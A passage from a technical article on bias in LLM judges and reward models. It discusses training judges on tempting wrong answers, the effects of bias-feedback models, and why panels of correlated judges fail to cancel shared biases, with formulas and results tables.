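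Even if the judge sees only plain text, a reward model trained on the original responses can learn to reward markdown. If the stronger models also use more markdown, it will still correlate with winning. Training the reward model on the plain-text versions avoids this, but then it won't have trained on the kind of formatted responses it will later have to score.

### Training the judge on attractive wrong answers

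A developer can also remove a judge's bias by training the judge. Zhou and colleagues started with pairs of preferred and rejected responses and had GPT-4o write extra rejected responses, which contained subtle errors but also a feature that might appeal to a judge, such as length, citations or formatting. They then had GPT-4o check that the preferred response was still the best, and removed the 11.9% of new examples that failed.

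To train a reward model on these sets, they used this penalty:

−ln [e^(s₊/τ) / (e^(s₊/τ) + e^(s₋/τ) + Σ e^(s̃/τ))]

Here s₊ is the score of the preferred response, s₋ that of the original rejected response and each s̃ that of a tempting one. The constant τ, which they set to 0.5, controls how much a difference in score matters. With only the first two responses and τ at 1, this is the Bradley–Terry penalty. Suppose τ is 0.5 and the preferred response scores 2, the original rejected one 0 and a tempting one 1.5. The penalty is 0.33 with the tempting response and 0.02 without it, so training works almost entirely to widen the gap between the tempting response and the preferred one.

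They also trained a judge that writes out its reasoning, using reinforcement learning that rewards correct verdicts. To test both, they took pairs with human labels, added one of up to 12 kinds of bias that favoured the worse response, and counted how many correct verdicts became wrong. These are the results in percent for judges based on Qwen 2.5 7B:

| Judge | Tempting examples in training | Accuracy, original pairs | Accuracy, biased pairs | Correct verdicts that became wrong |
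|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning judge | No | 73.1 | 64.9 | 20.7 |
| Reasoning judge | Yes | 72.1 | 77.4 | 10.8 |
| Reward model | No | 74.3 | 58.4 | 30.4 |
| Reward model | Yes | 75.5 | 80.5 | 12.2 |

The measured bias fell by about half or more, while agreement with people on the original pairs changed by only about a point in either direction. The tempting examples lowered the reasoning judge's score on all four general benchmarks, by 0.7 to 3.7 points. The reward model improved on two and got worse on two. Zhou and colleagues' claim that the method largely preserves general ability is fair, but these results don't show that it makes the labels more accurate overall.

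Both trained judges did 5 points better on biased pairs, where the added features were present, than on pairs without them. This is suspicious, because a judge that had learned to ignore the features should do about equally well on both. The judges have probably learned to treat length, citations and formatting as signs of a wrong answer, because GPT-4o had added those features only to rejected responses. Filtering the test pairs may also have made the biased versions easier. The training data would need the same features in preferred responses too, to break the link between a feature and the label rather than reverse it.

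A reward model with a reversed bias could lead a language model to avoid headings and sources where they are useful. Zhou and colleagues did not optimise a language model against their reward models, so the size of this effect is unknown.

Training against some biases may not help with others. Yin and colleagues also tested RBD-8B, a separate model that was trained on four biases and gives the judge feedback on its verdict. The feedback improved all three judges' accuracy on the length pairs but lowered it on formatting, which was not one of the four biases. RBD-8B had been trained on position bias, but its feedback reduced the share of pairs on which Gemma gave the same verdict in both orders from 83.7% to 60.4%.

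### Panels of judges

A panel takes a vote among several models, in the hope that their errors will cancel. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine judges from seven companies. If φ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges, a panel of k judges is worth about this many independent ones:

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

On 1,000 pairs from RewardBench, the correlation φ between judges was 0.44, so the nine judges were worth about two independent ones (9 / (1 + 8 × 0.44)). Adding more judges with the same correlation would not raise this above 1/0.44, or about 2.3. The panel chose the correct response on 92.7% of pairs, less often than the best single judge, which scored 95.5%. Nine independent judges with the same individual error rates should have reached 99.5% as a panel.

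Without trusted labels, a developer can't tell which judge is best, so a panel is still a sensible choice. In one of Kohli's other tests, where judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, the panel scored 72.0% and its members averaged 67.5%. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy raised the panel's score by only 0.2 points.

Choosing models from different companies did little to make the errors independent. In the same test, the correlation was 0.39 between companies and 0.44 within them. Asking the judges to reason before answering made their errors more alike, raising φ from 0.39 to 0.46, and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. The judges were classifying pairs of sentences, and Kohli cautions that their errors may be more or less correlated when they evaluate open-ended responses.

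Voting is least useful against a bias that the judges share. Suppose three judges each choose the markdown version of two equally good responses 75% of the time. If they choose independently, the majority picks markdown with probability 0.75³ + 3 × 0.75² × 0.25, or 84%. If they always choose alike, the probability stays at 75%. The panel removes random errors, which a reward model could average out anyway, but keeps or strengthens the shared bias, which the reward model will learn. A vote can cancel a bias only if some judges have the opposite one, so a developer has to measure each judge's bias before choosing the panel.
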